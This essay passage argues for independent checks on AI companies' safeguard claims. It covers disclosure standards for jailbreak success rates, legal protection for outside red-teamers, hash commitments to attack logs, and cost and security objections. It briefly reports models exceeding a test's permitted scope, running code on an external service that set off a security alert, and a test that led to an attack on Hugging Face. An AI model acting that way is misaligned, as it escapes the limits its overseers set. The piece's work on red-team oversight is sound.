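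### Reporting standards and protection for testers

A reporting standard would be much cheaper than an audit. It could require every company to publish the number of attempts, the share of scenarios broken and the exact model version alongside any attack success rate. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025, and in May it published an example of how a developer could use such evaluations to argue that its safeguards are adequate. A standard would make gaps like the missing scores in OpenAI's August card easier to spot. But a company could report everything required and still have made a mistake, so a standard works best if somebody can check a sample of the reports.

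Outside testers who have no agreement with a company also risk being mistaken for attackers. OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and the company counts on refusals and account bans to slow down anyone who keeps probing for dangerous biological information. An honest researcher making 6,000 attempts could easily lose their account before finishing. Researchers may also worry that a company will accuse them of breaking its terms of use.

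A company could promise not to ban or sue people who follow published rules, such as using only their own test accounts and reporting serious flaws privately before publishing them. Bug bounties already offer similar protection, but usually only for the products and types of flaw the company has chosen. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far vulnerability disclosure practices for ordinary software could be adapted to AI safeguards.

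Such a promise would probably lead to more tests and more reports of weaknesses, including ones the company had not thought to look for. Testers still could not verify the 0.05%, because they would not have GPT-Red. Criminals might also claim to be researchers, so a company would need to keep the right to block dangerous output even when it does not punish the person who asked for it.

### Proving later what a company knew

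Cryptographic commitments could help outsiders later check claims about attacks that are too dangerous to publish now. The company keeps its file on the attack private but publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. With a good method, it is practically impossible to make a second file with the same hash. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not altered the contents. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses about what the file contains.

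OpenAI could have committed in this way to a file of all of GPT-Red's attempts against Sol, with the replies and grades. It could release the file once its newer models resisted those attacks and the older ones were out of use, and outsiders could then recount the successes.

A commitment proves that the file existed by a given date, but not that its contents are true or complete. A company could also commit to five sets of results and later open only the most flattering one. To prevent this, it would have to open every commitment by a fixed date or explain publicly why it had not.

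The method would be more useful if companies applied it before a test. If OpenAI committed to the tasks, the number of attempts and the counting rule before it ran GPT-Red, readers could later confirm that it had not chosen the measure after seeing the results. An auditor would still have to check that OpenAI had run the test as planned.

### Objections about security and cost

Companies' main objection to deeper checks is that the information could help attackers. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards for this reason. The concern is legitimate, but OpenAI could share GPT-Red's results privately with selected outsiders, as it did with its scenarios for new biological threats. It kept those scenarios out of the card, and the outsiders helped it develop six further tasks for testing its defences.

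Outside testing can also create risks. During one of AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 ran code on an external service and set off a security alert in AISI's infrastructure. After models exceeded the permitted scope of another AISI test, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation while ensuring testing practices kept up with more capable models. Better isolation seems more sensible than less outside testing, especially since OpenAI's own test led to the attack on Hugging Face. Reading old logs doesn't carry this risk, because no model has to run.

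Some checks are harder to arrange because they take more resources. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early models without safeguards are not standard products, so a company may need extra technical resources to provide them. They also say that intellectual property and legal concerns can make outside testing impractical. AISI's access to OpenAI's biological safeguards required custom engineering, which a small company might struggle to provide.

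Checking the 0.05% figure should take few resources by comparison, because OpenAI has already trained GPT-Red and run the test. An evaluator would need a few thousand more attempts or a copy of the logs, plus some staff time and a confidentiality agreement. Smaller developers without a comparable attacker could share the cost of a common one, which would also make their results easier to compare.
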